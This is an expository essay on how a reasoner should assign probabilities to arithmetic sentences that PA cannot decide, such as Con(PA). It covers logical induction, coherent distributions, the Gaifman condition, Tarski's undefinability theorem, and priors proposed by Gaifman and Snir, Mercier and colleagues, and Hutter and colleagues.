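# Which beliefs about undecidable sentences are reasonable: the missing account of good priors in logical induction

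## The question and the logic it rests on

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual list of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Con(PA) is the arithmetical sentence "no proof from the axioms of PA ends in a contradiction". Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is free of contradiction, Con(PA) can't be proved from PA's axioms. It can't be refuted from them either if the axioms are true of the natural numbers, as nearly all mathematicians think. What probability should a reasoner who accepts PA give to Con(PA)?

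A natural answer is "very close to 1". Anyone who accepts the axioms presumably thinks they are true, and true axioms do not lead to contradictions. Gerhard Gentzen also published a consistency proof in 1936, though it uses a principle of induction that goes beyond PA. But the reasoners in *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, have less to go on, because they have only the theorems of PA. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that sets a price between 0 and 1 on mathematical sentences and revises the prices each day as a theorem prover supplies new theorems. No efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these prices at limited risk. The prices converge, and the limits behave as probabilities. For an inductor that works from PA, the limit for Con(PA) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues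 point out that their theorems do not guarantee that it is high.

Whether this is a fault in the inductor or a fair response to what proofs can show depends on some logic.

### Proofs and independent sentences

A base theory, written Γ, is the set of axioms that a reasoner's proofs start from. PA is the example throughout. It has a few axioms about zero, the successor operation ("add one"), addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every property that its language can express. By the induction axiom for a property, if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the step from "φ" and "if φ then ψ" to "ψ". "PA proves φ" means that some proof from PA's axioms ends with φ.

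Checking a proof is mechanical, so a computer can go through all strings of symbols in order of length and eventually print every theorem of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who on day n knows exactly the theorems with proofs of at most n characters. But no program can identify every sentence that the computer will never print.

A sentence is independent of the base theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it, so independence is relative to the axioms. If we add Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, it has a one-line proof. But PA + Con(PA) has its own consistency sentence, Con(PA + Con(PA)), and Gödel's argument applies to that sentence too. The same happens after any further addition, as long as the theory stays consistent and a computer can still list its axioms.

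### Why "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA

A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with operations on them, in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from the one above, Γ proves a sentence exactly when it holds in every model of Γ, and a theory has a model exactly when it is consistent. An independent sentence is therefore true in some models and false in others. Con(PA) is independent of PA and true of the ordinary numbers, so PA must have other models in which it is false.

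We can get such a nonstandard model by adding to PA a new symbol c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, say those up to c > 1000, and the ordinary numbers satisfy those if c stands for 1001. So the enlarged theory is consistent and has a model. In that model c is larger than every ordinary number. It has a predecessor, because PA proves that every number except 0 has one, and the predecessor is also larger than every ordinary number. So c sits in a block that extends endlessly in both directions, with further blocks above it, around 2c, and below it, around half of c. Every nonstandard model begins with a copy of 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by blocks of this kind.

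PA together with the negation of Con(PA) is consistent, because a contradiction between them would give a proof of Con(PA) from PA, which Gödel excluded. The combination therefore has a model, M. Gödel's method assigns a code number to each string of symbols, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers, so some element p of M satisfies the arithmetical description of "a proof of a contradiction from PA". If p were an ordinary number, it would code a real proof of a contradiction from PA, because checking whether an ordinary number codes such a proof is a finite calculation, and all models of PA agree on finite calculations. So p must be one of the extra elements, and the "proof" it codes has more symbols than any ordinary number can count.

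Any check a person could carry out gives the same result in M as in the ordinary numbers. For each ordinary number n, it is true in M that no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols, and M differs only beyond all the ordinary numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues give this as the reason the inductor stays uncertain about Con(PA). The stream of theorems never supplies evidence against nonstandard numbers, so the inductor keeps some probability on them.

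### Coherent distributions

A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that extends PA and contains, for every sentence of the language, either the sentence or its negation. The sentences true in any given model of PA form a completion. Different models can share a completion. For example, the trick with c, applied to all the truths of arithmetic instead of PA, gives nonstandard models that have the same completion as the ordinary numbers. Probabilities of sentences can therefore distinguish between completions, but not between models that agree on every sentence.

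One can also build a completion by going through a list of all sentences and adding each one, or its negation if the axioms and earlier choices refute it. If they neither prove nor refute a sentence, adding either it or its negation keeps the theory consistent. Gödel's theorem applies again after any finite number of choices, so there are always more undecided sentences, and PA has as many completions as there are infinite sequences of heads and tails.

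A coherent distribution is a probability measure on the completions of the base theory Γ, meaning that it spreads a total weight of 1 over them. The probability P(φ) of a sentence is the weight of the completions that contain φ. An equivalent definition, which goes back to work by Haim Gaifman in 1964, mentions only sentences. It requires that every theorem of Γ get probability 1, that every refutable sentence get 0, and that P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever Γ refutes "φ and ψ". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove this equivalence for PA.

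Let B be Con(PA) and let A be Con(PA + Con(PA)). Both are independent of PA. PA proves that A implies B, since any contradiction that follows from PA also follows from the larger theory. A coherent reasoner divides a weight of 1 among the four combinations of true and false for A and B, and must give 0 to "A and not B" because PA refutes it. Coherence doesn't determine how to divide the weight among the other three, since each is consistent with PA. Both sentences hold in the standard model, both fail in M, and by Gödel's theorem for PA + Con(PA), there is a model in which B holds and A fails.

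| Reasoner | A and B | A, not B | B, not A | neither | P(A) | P(B) | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | yes |
| Suspicious | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| Trusts PA, doubts the extension | 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | yes |
| Treats A and B as two fair coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |

The two probabilities determine the weights. "A and B" gets P(A), "B, not A" gets P(B) − P(A), and "neither" gets 1 − P(B). None of these can be negative, so coherence requires only that P(A) ≤ P(B). Infinitely many assignments remain, one for each pair of numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfies this inequality.

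Someone whose probabilities violate this demand can lose money by betting on them. Suppose someone quotes 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, and trades at those prices in tickets that pay one dollar if the sentence is true. A customer can sell them a ticket on A, buy one on B, and keep the ten-cent difference. The ticket on B is worth at least as much as the ticket on A in every completion, so the customer cannot lose, even though PA will never decide either sentence.

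A stronger requirement is that the distribution be non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives every independent sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Since "B and not A" is itself independent, the condition becomes 0 < P(A) < P(B) < 1. This excludes the borderline cases, but all three coherent reasoners in the table still satisfy it. The trusting one gives the consistency of arithmetic a probability of 0.99 and the suspicious one gives it 0.02, and neither makes a mistake that we could detect with the probability calculus or PA.

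### Kinds of sentence, and what a program can compute

Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by their opening quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there is".

- A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, a checkable fact holds", where a checkable fact is one that a finite calculation settles. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. So is Con(PA): for every n, no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols.
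- A Σ1 sentence has the form "for some n, a checkable fact holds", such as "some odd number equals the sum of its proper divisors".
- A Π2 sentence has the form "for all n there is an m such that a checkable fact holds", such as the twin prime conjecture: beyond every n there is a prime m for which m + 2 is also prime.

These forms matter to a reasoner because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If some number has the property, a search will find it, and the calculation that confirms it can serve as a proof. An independent Σ1 sentence is therefore false of the ordinary numbers, and an independent Π1 sentence, whose negation is Σ1, is true of them. So for anyone who means the ordinary numbers, a probability near 0 for Con(PA) is a poor one, even if it is coherent. But PA cannot prove that a sentence is independent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in PA that some sentence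 has no proof would also yield Con(PA).

A finite calculation cannot always confirm a counterexample to a false Π2 sentence. For example, a counterexample to the twin prime conjecture would be a number with no twin primes beyond it, and no finite calculation can show that there are none. Some independent Π2 sentences are true of the ordinary numbers and others are false, so a reasoner who knows that one is independent cannot tell from this whether it is more likely to be true or false.

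The remaining distinction is whether a distribution is computable, meaning that a program can take any sentence and any margin of error and print a number within that margin of the sentence's probability. Mercier and colleagues show that no coherent distribution over PA is computable. If one were, a program could go through the list of all sentences and, at each step, choose whichever of the sentence and its negation it first confirms to have positive probability together with the earlier choices. At least one of the two must have positive probability, and the program can confirm this in finitely many steps by computing the probability with smaller and smaller margins of error. The choices would form a completion of PA that a program can print, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

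The next best thing is a limit-computable distribution. A program prints an endless sequence of guesses for each sentence, and the guesses converge to the right value, but nothing indicates when they are close. The completion built by going down the list is of this kind. On day n the program assumes that a sentence is safe to add unless it has found a refutation of at most n symbols. The guess for any one sentence changes only finitely often, but nobody can name the day after which it will not change again. Mercier and colleagues construct coherent, limit-computable distributions over PA by mixing completions of this sort. They nevertheless write that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile", because the user cannot tell at any finite stage how far off the guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

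This complaint applies only partly to a logical inductor. Its limit beliefs, written P∞, are only limit-computable, but each day's prices are computable. On sentences that PA decides, those prices can become accurate long before a proof is found. On sentences independent of PA, no proof in PA can show whether a price was good.

A still weaker requirement is that a distribution be arithmetically definable, meaning that some formula of arithmetic, with any number of alternating quantifiers, defines its values. Every computable distribution is limit-computable, and every limit-computable distribution is arithmetically definable. Alfred Tarski proved that truth in the standard model is not arithmetically definable, so it belongs to none of these classes. A distribution that gave probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic would be correct about every independent sentence, but no program could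 converge to it.

### Three open matters

A prior over sentences is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives where proof does not settle the matter. The question of what makes such a prior good has three parts. The first is how to choose among coherent distributions. The limit beliefs of a logical inductor are coherent and non-dogmatic, and so are those of the trusting and the suspicious reasoner, once each has suitably extended its probabilities in the table to all other sentences. If 0.99 is a better probability for Con(PA) than 0.02, the reason must be something other than coherence, and we would like to know whether it also applies to Π2 sentences.

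Gaifman proposed that the probability of a universal sentence "for all n, ψ(n)" should equal the limit of the probabilities of "ψ(0) and ... and ψ(n)". This is now known as the Gaifman condition, and the inductor violates it on Con(PA). PA proves each instance, so each finite conjunction of instances has limit probability 1, but Con(PA) stays below 1, and the remaining probability lies on completions like that of M. Garrabrant and colleagues knew and accepted this, because no computable method of refining beliefs can both have a coherent limit and satisfy the Gaifman condition. It is debatable whether that condition was the right one to give up.

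The last part of the question is where the inductor's opinions about independent sentences come from. The algorithm in the 2016 paper combines the trades of a list of traders, which are efficiently computable betting strategies, into a single set of prices. When theorems cannot correct a price, the order of the list and the weight of each trader may determine it. The inductor's probability for Con(PA) would then rest on an arbitrary prior that its designer chose unintentionally.

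## Gaifman's condition on quantified sentences, 1964 to 1982, and its price

Coherence leaves the probability of Con(PA) open because the probabilities of a universal sentence's instances only set an upper bound on the probability of the sentence itself. "For all n, ψ(n)" implies each finite conjunction "ψ(0) and ... and ψ(n)", so a coherent reasoner cannot give it a higher probability than any of these conjunctions. The conjunctions get stronger as n grows, so their probabilities never rise and approach a limit. The universal sentence may have any probability up to that limit. For Con(PA) the limit is 1, but a coherent reasoner can still give Con(PA) a probability of 0.02.

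Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, closed this gap by requiring the probability of the universal sentence to equal that limit. An equivalent rule for "there is" sentences requires P(for some n, ψ(n)) to be the limit of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or ... or ψ(n)) as n grows. The two are equivalent because "for some n, ψ(n)" is the negation of "for all n, not ψ(n)", and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss, who extended Gaifman's work in 1966, named the rule after him.

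### Names for every object

The rule comes from inductive logic, which tries to measure how far evidence supports a hypothesis by assigning probabilities to sentences. Rudolf Carnap, who started this programme, used a language with a list of names, a few one-place predicates such as "is white", and no quantifiers (Gaifman and Snir 1982, *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*). Gaifman assigned probabilities to all the sentences of a language with quantifiers. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, credits him, and Scott and Krauss after him, with a probabilistic counterpart of model theory, the part of logic that studies sentences through the structures in which they hold. Anyone who adds quantifiers to Carnap's language has to decide how the probability of "all swans are white" depends on the probabilities of "swan 1 is white", "swan 2 is white"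 and so on.

If every object has a name, a universal claim is equivalent to all its instances together. No sentence can list infinitely many instances, so the natural substitute is to make the claim's probability the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite lists. Mercier and colleagues add that this rule can appeal even to someone who doubts that every object has a name. An empiricist may hold that no question about swans should remain open once we have observed every swan in the sequence. Someone with practical aims may care only about the objects we will come across, which also form a sequence.

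The rule also affects what a reasoner can learn from examples. Suppose a reasoner gives "all swans are white" a probability of 0.6, while the probability that the first n swans are white falls towards 0.8 as n grows. After seeing n white swans, the reasoner's probability for the universal claim is 0.6 divided by the probability that the first n are white, which never rises above 0.75. This reasoner could see that every swan is white and still think it at least 25 per cent likely that some swan is not. Under Gaifman's rule, the probability that the first n are white would fall towards 0.6, and the ratio would approach 1. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove that belief in a universal sentence approaches 1 as its instances are observed exactly when the sentence starts with a positive probability and Gaifman's rule holds for it.

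The distribution in the example gives weight 0.2 to completions that contain "swan n is white" for every n and also "some swan is not white". These completions are consistent, because a model may contain objects without names. The model M from the previous section is an arithmetical case, since it contains a "proof" of a contradiction that no ordinary number codes. Hutter and colleagues show that a distribution satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when it gives total weight 0 to models in which a universal sentence fails although it holds of every named object.

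The Gaifman condition requires more than countable additivity, the usual axiom that the probability of infinitely many mutually exclusive events together is the sum of their probabilities. Hutter and colleagues show that countable additivity holds automatically over the set of all models because of the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model whenever each finite part of it has one. Countable additivity already implies that the probabilities of the finite lists converge to the weight of the completions that contain every instance. The Gaifman condition adds that, except for a set of weight 0, those completions also contain the universal sentence.

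### Why only the truth remains in arithmetic

Every natural number has a name in the language of PA: 0, the successor of 0, the successor of that, and so on. If a coherent distribution P over PA satisfies Gaifman's condition, then P(φ) = 1 for every sentence φ that is true of the natural numbers, and P(φ) = 0 for every false one. The proof starts with the simplest sentences and adds one quantifier at a time.

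1. *Checkable facts.* PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so by coherence the true ones get 1 and the false ones 0.
2. *True Σ1 sentences.* PA proves all of these too, as the previous section explained, so by coherence they get 1.
3. *False Σ1 sentences.* If "for some n, ψ(n)" is false, where ψ(n) is checkable, then ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on are all false. PA refutes each of them, so it refutes each finite disjunction "ψ(0) or ... or ψ(n)", and every one of these has probability 0. Their limit is 0, and by the Gaifman condition the sentence gets 0.
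4. *Π1 sentences.* Each is equivalent to the negation of a Σ1 sentence. If the Σ1 sentence has probability 0, its negation has probability 1, and the other way round.
5. *Σ2 sentences.* These have the form "for some n, ψ(n)", where each ψ(n) is now a Π1 sentence. If one is true, some ψ(k) is true and has probability 1 by step 4, so the disjunctions that include ψ(k) have probability 1, and so does their limit. If it is false, every ψ(n) has probability 0 by step 4. A finite disjunction of sentences with probability 0 also has probability 0, and so does the limit.
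6. *The rest.* Π2 sentences are equivalent to negations of Σ2 sentences, and step 5 then applies to the next level. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with finitely many quantifiers at the front, so repeating these steps eventually reaches it.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 need only coherence. Step 3 also needs Gaifman's condition, and it rules out the suspicious reasoner of the previous section, because "some number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA" is a false Σ1 sentence that PA cannot refute. PA does refute each instance, so coherence gives every instance probability 0, and Gaifman's condition then gives the whole sentence probability 0.

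Mercier and colleagues prove the same theorem, but their printed version has two slips. At the Σ1 level, they cite only the fact that PA proves the true sentences, which doesn't explain why the false ones should get probability 0. Their additivity clause also has P(φ) times P(ψ) instead of P(φ) plus P(ψ). If φ is a theorem and ψ is its negation, the product would force ψ to have probability 1, even though it is refutable. The theorem is correct once the sum is restored and step 3 is added.

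The condition thus leaves exactly one coherent distribution, which gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 to every sentence that is false. Con(PA) gets 1, and so does Con(PA + Con(PA)). Goldbach's conjecture gets 1 if it is true, whether or not PA or any other theory we accept can prove it. The trusting reasoner, who gave Con(PA) a probability of 0.99, and the suspicious one both violate the condition. But this distribution leaves no room for uncertainty, so the condition also forbids the coherent opinion of a mathematician who thinks the twin prime conjecture very likely and is waiting for a proof.

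The condition also rules out non-dogmatism. "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA, so a non-dogmatic reasoner gives it a positive probability, but under the condition its probability is 0. Hutter and colleagues point out the same conflict in their more general setting and respond by weakening non-dogmatism. They require a positive probability only for sentences that hold in some model where every false universal sentence has a named counterexample, and they construct a prior that meets both this requirement and the Gaifman condition. In arithmetic, however, the weaker requirement changes nothing, because the only completion of PA with such a model is the set of arithmetical truths.

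### Why no formula can define the distribution

By Tarski's theorem on truth, we can neither compute nor approach by computation a function P that is always right about arithmetic, giving every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Suppose a formula of arithmetic defined the values of P by picking out, for each sentence and each n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability. For n = 2, the fraction would be at least 3/4 for true sentences and at most 1/4 for false ones. "The fraction for n = 2 is greater than 1/2" would then be a formula that holds of the code numbers of exactly the true sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

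Tarski showed that there is no such formula. For any formula T(x), Gödel's coding technique lets us construct a sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to "T does not hold of the code number of λ". If T held of exactly the true sentences, λ would be true if and only if it was not true, which is impossible. So every T is wrong about at least one sentence, and no formula defines P.

This explains the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues cite when they give up the Gaifman condition. If a program revises its probabilities day by day and they converge, the limits are arithmetically definable, because a formula can say that from some day onwards all the program's probabilities lie within a given distance of them. If the limits were also coherent and satisfied the condition, they would define arithmetical truth. Giving the program the answers to some list of undecidable questions, such as which programs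 halt, wouldn't help, because as long as a formula defines the list, another formula defines the limits.

The obstacle is the requirement that one function cover all sentences. For any fixed number of alternating quantifiers, a formula can define truth for the sentences with at most that many. A reasoner could therefore satisfy the condition for a limited class of sentences, though the complexity required grows with the class. A 2013 theorem concerns the extent to which a limit-computable distribution can do this for Π1 and Π2 sentences.

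### Gaifman and Snir's division between arithmetic and the world

In the papers from 1956 on that Mercier and colleagues take as their starting point, Hilary Putnam required an inductive logic to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities that are in some sense accessible. The second requirement came from his view of an inductive logic as the design of a "learning machine" that would extrapolate regularities from data. Scientific hypotheses involve numbers, so the language needs at least arithmetic. But if the language includes arithmetic and the probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition, no such machine can exist. Gaifman later credited Putnam with being the first to see that a richer language makes probabilities less accessible.

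Gaifman and Snir dealt with the problem by treating arithmetic and empirical matters differently. Their language adds a few empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic, such as H(n) for "toss number n lands heads". A world is a model whose objects are the natural numbers and in which the arithmetical symbols have their ordinary meaning. Worlds differ only in the empirical predicates, so H(13) is true in some worlds and false in others, while an arithmetical sentence is true in all of them or false in all of them. A probability gives 1 to every sentence that is true in all worlds, is additive over mutually exclusive sentences, and satisfies the Gaifman condition. By stipulation, then, every true arithmetical sentence gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0, and the reasoner is uncertain only about how the tosses fall.

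Gaifman and Snir prove that, within this framework, the condition makes a probability fully determined by its values on elementary sentences, which combine claims about particular cases, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 7 does not". For a fair coin, any particular results of k tosses have probability 1/2ᵏ. The probability of "some toss lands heads" is the limit of the probabilities of "toss 0 or toss 1 or ... or toss n lands heads", which are 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so it is 1. The probability of "every toss lands heads" is the limit of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 0. "Heads come up infinitely often" can be read as "for every m there is a later toss that lands heads". For each m, the claim that a later toss lands heads has probability 1 by the same calculation. Every finite conjunction of these claims then has probability 1, and so does the whole sentence, because its probability is the limit of theirs.

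Since the elementary values determine all the others, Gaifman and Snir call a probability definable if a formula of arithmetic defines its elementary values. They note that the full probability function is never definable, for the reason Tarski gave. By their standard the fair coin is as simple as possible, because a program can compute 1/2ᵏ, and so is any biased coin whose bias a program can compute.

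Suppose such a reasoner checks one sentence after another from a list that suffices to tell any two worlds apart, such as the list of all tosses. Gaifman and Snir prove that, with probability 1, the reasoner's probability for any hypothesis approaches 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. If two reasoners rule out the same possibilities at the start, their largest disagreement over any hypothesis in the language also shrinks to 0 with probability 1. These probabilities are calculated from the prior that the reasoner began with, so people can take reassurance from the theorem about a prior only if they already hold it. Gaifman and Snir describe the result as an "inner justification" and add that it does not justify any particular prior. Without further assumptions, the theorem also does not establish how long the convergence takes.

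The choice of prior does matter in their framework, and they describe one way in which priors differ. Fair-coin probabilities give 0 to "toss n lands heads exactly when n is a prime number", and no run of results that fits the rule can raise that probability above 0. Gaifman and Snir call this dogmatism. A reasoner can avoid it for a single rule by mixing a little weight on that rule into the fair-coin prior. But they prove that priors must be harder to define if they give positive probability to wider classes of possible hypotheses. Someone who uses a definable prior can always switch to a less dogmatic one, but the new prior will be more complex.

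None of this helps a person who is unsure about Con(PA). Gaifman and Snir's reasoner can learn about coins, but it gives every arithmetical sentence its correct probability from the start. Evidence cannot change those probabilities, because arithmetical sentences have the same truth value in every world.

### The objection of 2026

Mercier and colleagues object that Gaifman and Snir satisfy Putnam's second demand only by giving up the first. On their account, a formula defines a function on elementary sentences, which contain no arithmetic except the numerals. The definable part of the prior thus covers little more than Carnap's original language, and Mercier and colleagues ask why one should bring in arithmetic at all.

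This seems right as a complaint about access. Consider the sentence "Goldbach's conjecture is true and toss 1 lands heads". For a fair coin, its probability is 1/2 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. The elementary values determine which, and a program can compute every one of them, but nobody today knows the answer. Calling such a prior computable uses the word in a weaker sense than Putnam's machine would need. The arithmetical part of the language is still useful, because it lets one state hypotheses such as "the sequence of tosses follows a rule that a program can compute", which the learning theorem covers. Probabilists also routinely specify a distribution by its values on simple events and let these determine the rest.

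One compromise is to require definability for elementary sentences and for arithmetical sentences up to some fixed number of quantifiers. Mercier and colleagues reject this as "draconian", because a computable prior would then be possible only for the checkable part of arithmetic.

They next ask which of the three requirements to relax: probability 1 for sentences true in all worlds, additivity, or the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues argue that one cannot drop the Gaifman condition and keep Gaifman and Snir's worlds, because those worlds imply it. If the objects of every world are exactly the named ones, then "for some n, ψ(n)" is true in a world only when at least one of the instances ψ(0), ψ(1), … is true there. The worlds where the sentence holds are therefore the union of the worlds where the instances hold, and the probability of that union is the limit, as k grows, of the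 probability that at least one of ψ(0), …, ψ(k) is true.

The last step needs countable additivity, which the other two requirements do not guarantee. Mercier and colleagues take it from a lemma of Gaifman and Snir, but the lemma covers only probabilities that already satisfy the Gaifman condition. Without that condition, the claim fails once the language has an empirical predicate. Let W(n) mean "ticket n wins", and for each number k let there be a world in which only ticket k wins. A nonprincipal ultrafilter gives every set of these worlds a probability of 0 or 1. These probabilities add up over finitely many exclusive sets, the set of all the worlds gets 1, and every finite set gets 0. Then "some ticket wins" has probability 1, while "ticket 0 or ... or ticket n wins" has probability 0 for every n. The other two requirements hold, but the Gaifman condition fails. Hutter and colleagues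 similarly remark that the compactness theorem is not available over models without unnamed exceptions, and that countable additivity depends on the condition.

Assuming countable additivity, as most probabilists do, fixes this. The assumption is unnecessary in pure arithmetic, because all worlds agree on arithmetical sentences, so giving probability 1 to whatever is true in all worlds already gives probability 1 to every arithmetical truth. Either way, Mercier and colleagues' conclusion still holds for arithmetic, and a reasoner who wants a definable distribution has to give up the fixed worlds as well as the condition.

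### Probabilities that follow proof

Their replacement depends on what PA proves instead of what holds in all worlds. This gives the coherent distributions of the previous section again, which allow nonstandard models. Some of these distributions are limit-computable (Δ2). Mercier and colleagues construct them using Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that a formula of arithmetic can define a completion of PA.

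A single completion makes a poor prior because it gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, and evidence cannot change either value. Mercier and colleagues build several completions, each from PA and a different finite set of empirical claims such as "toss 3 lands heads", and give each a positive fraction as its weight. The mixture and its conditional probabilities are limit-computable, and evidence about the tosses can change the probabilities it assigns.

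However, these mixtures are a poor choice of beliefs about independent sentences. Each completion comes from the previous section's procedure, which goes down a list of all sentences. If the list begins with Con(PA), every completion contains it and it gets probability 1, but it gets 0 if the list begins with its negation, and the order of the list is arbitrary. Whatever the order, the mixtures are also dogmatic, because they give probability 0 to some sentences that are consistent with PA. With ten completions, for example, one can find eleven sentences that are each consistent with PA but exclude one another. Each completion contains at most one of them, so at least one has probability 0. The construction proves that such distributions exist, which is why Mercier and colleagues offer it, but it gives no reason to prefer one coherent distribution over another.

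Mercier and colleagues also settle whether a coherent distribution over PA could do better than limit-computability without being fully computable. A program might, for example, approach each probability from below, so that a bound such as "at least 0.7" would never have to be withdrawn. This corresponds to the Σ1 level of definability, and approach from above corresponds to Π1. They prove that no coherent distribution over PA is at either level. A program that gave rising lower bounds for every sentence would give them for both φ and "not φ". Because the two probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the lower bound for "not φ" from 1 gives an upper bound for φ, and the two bounds would converge on P(φ). The distance between them would bound the error, so the distribution would be computable, and no coherent distribution over PA is. The same argument works for upper bounds.

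This is why Mercier and colleagues judge limit-computable priors unsatisfying for Putnam's purposes. They consider a defence by analogy with statistics, where scientists use many methods that have guarantees only for very large samples. But for those methods, theory usually provides some information about how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, and no comparable guarantee exists for a limit-computable prior.

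They end with two directions for research. One is a still richer language, such as second-order arithmetic, which can express much of the analysis used in physics, though they expect computable probabilities to be even harder to find there. The other is a computable probability function that "learns *logically*", without having to give probability 1 to all theorems from the start. They suggest that such a reasoner might spread its probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent, or might only have to be certain of B after learning both A and "A implies B".

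This is close to the aim of logical induction, whose daily probabilities are computable but need not be coherent on any given day. Mercier and colleagues, writing ten years later, do not cite the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, but their bounds still apply to the inductor's limit beliefs, because those beliefs form a coherent distribution over PA. The limit beliefs therefore cannot be at the Σ1 or Π1 level.

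## Explicit priors over sentences, 2011 to 2016

Mercier and colleagues proved that coherent, limit-computable distributions over PA exist, but how their construction settles Con(PA) depends on an arbitrary list. Others had already tried to write down a prior that a reasoner could sensibly start from. At a 2011 workshop on probability and logic, Hutter and colleagues presented a distribution built to have the properties they wanted. Abram Demski described a random process that generates mathematical theories, and defined a sentence's probability as the chance that it appears in one.

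### Positive probability for whatever is possible

Hutter and colleagues ask what probabilities a reasoner who has probabilities for some sentences should give to the others. They want the answer to agree with deduction where deduction applies, and to let evidence raise belief in universal sentences. The Gaifman condition is one of their two main requirements. They take the other from the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of tiny probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. If probability 0 means impossibility, a reasoner must give positive probability to whatever is possible.

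They call a distribution strongly Cournot if it gives positive probability to every sentence that has a model. This is non-dogmatism for a reasoner who starts without axioms. It can clash with the Gaifman condition. For example, take a language with a single name, a, and a single predicate, "is white", and the sentence "a is white, and something is not white".

1. The sentence has a model with two objects, a white one called a and another that is not white and has no name. A strongly Cournot distribution therefore gives it a positive probability.
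2. The sentence is equivalent to "for some x, a is white and x is not white". By the Gaifman condition, its probability is the limit of the probabilities of finite disjunctions of its instances.
3. The only name is a, so the only instance is "a is white and a is not white". This is a contradiction and has probability 0, so the original sentence must have probability 0 too.

No distribution over this language can meet both requirements, so Hutter and colleagues weaken non-dogmatism as described in the previous section. They call a model separating if every universal sentence that is false in it has a named counterexample. They call a distribution Cournot, rather than strongly Cournot, if it gives positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model. The sentence about a has no separating model, so a Cournot distribution may give it probability 0.

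The weaker pair of requirements is well justified. Hutter and colleagues prove that a distribution meets both exactly when it can confirm every universal sentence that has a separating model, meaning that belief in the sentence approaches 1 as the reasoner observes its instances. Someone who wants to learn all such generalisations from examples therefore needs a distribution that meets both requirements.

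### How Hutter and colleagues build their prior

The construction is short.

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
2. For the sentence in position i, pick one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
4. Let the probability of any sentence be the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

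The sentence in position i gets probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)), so the distribution is Cournot. All the weight lies on separating models, so the distribution also satisfies the Gaifman condition.

A second construction works through a list of all sentences instead of picking models. At each sentence, it divides the weight of every branch between the sentence and its negation, giving no weight to a branch that has no separating model. Whenever a branch includes the negation of a universal sentence, the next step adds a counterexample and gives it the branch's whole weight. This ensures the Gaifman condition, but the other possible counterexamples get no weight, so the result is not Cournot. Hutter and colleagues fix this by mixing infinitely many such trees, each starting with a different sentence that has a separating model.

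Neither construction is a program. No algorithm can decide which sentences have a separating model, and Hutter and colleagues call the reasoning agent they sketch "fictitious" because many of its operations are incomputable.

A reasoner adds axioms to the prior by conditioning on them. If the new information is itself uncertain, Hutter and colleagues choose the distribution that fits the information and has the smallest relative entropy to the prior. Suppose the prior gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.4 and the reasoner wants 0.99. The method multiplies the weight of every model in which Con(PA) holds by 2.475 and divides the weight of every other model by 60, which preserves the proportions within each group. The 0.99 is an input, and the method provides no way to judge whether it is reasonable.

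### What this prior gives Con(PA)

Hutter and colleagues do not discuss Con(PA), but their approach implies that every coherent reasoner who accepts their version of the Peano axioms gives it probability 1, whatever the prior. They use higher-order logic, in which sentences can quantify over properties of numbers as well as over numbers, so they can state induction as one axiom about all properties. The resulting theory is much stronger than PA. It can define truth for the sentences of PA and prove that every theorem of PA is true, so it proves Con(PA). The difficulty is then what probability to give the consistency of the stronger axioms.

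To compare this prior with the others, we can apply the recipe to PA. Hutter and colleagues remark that most of their theory works in any logic with the compactness property, which ordinary first-order logic has. As the previous section noted, every separating model of the axioms in the language of PA agrees with the ordinary numbers on every sentence, so Con(PA) gets probability 1 however we order the list and choose the models. This is the distribution from the previous section that no formula of arithmetic can define.

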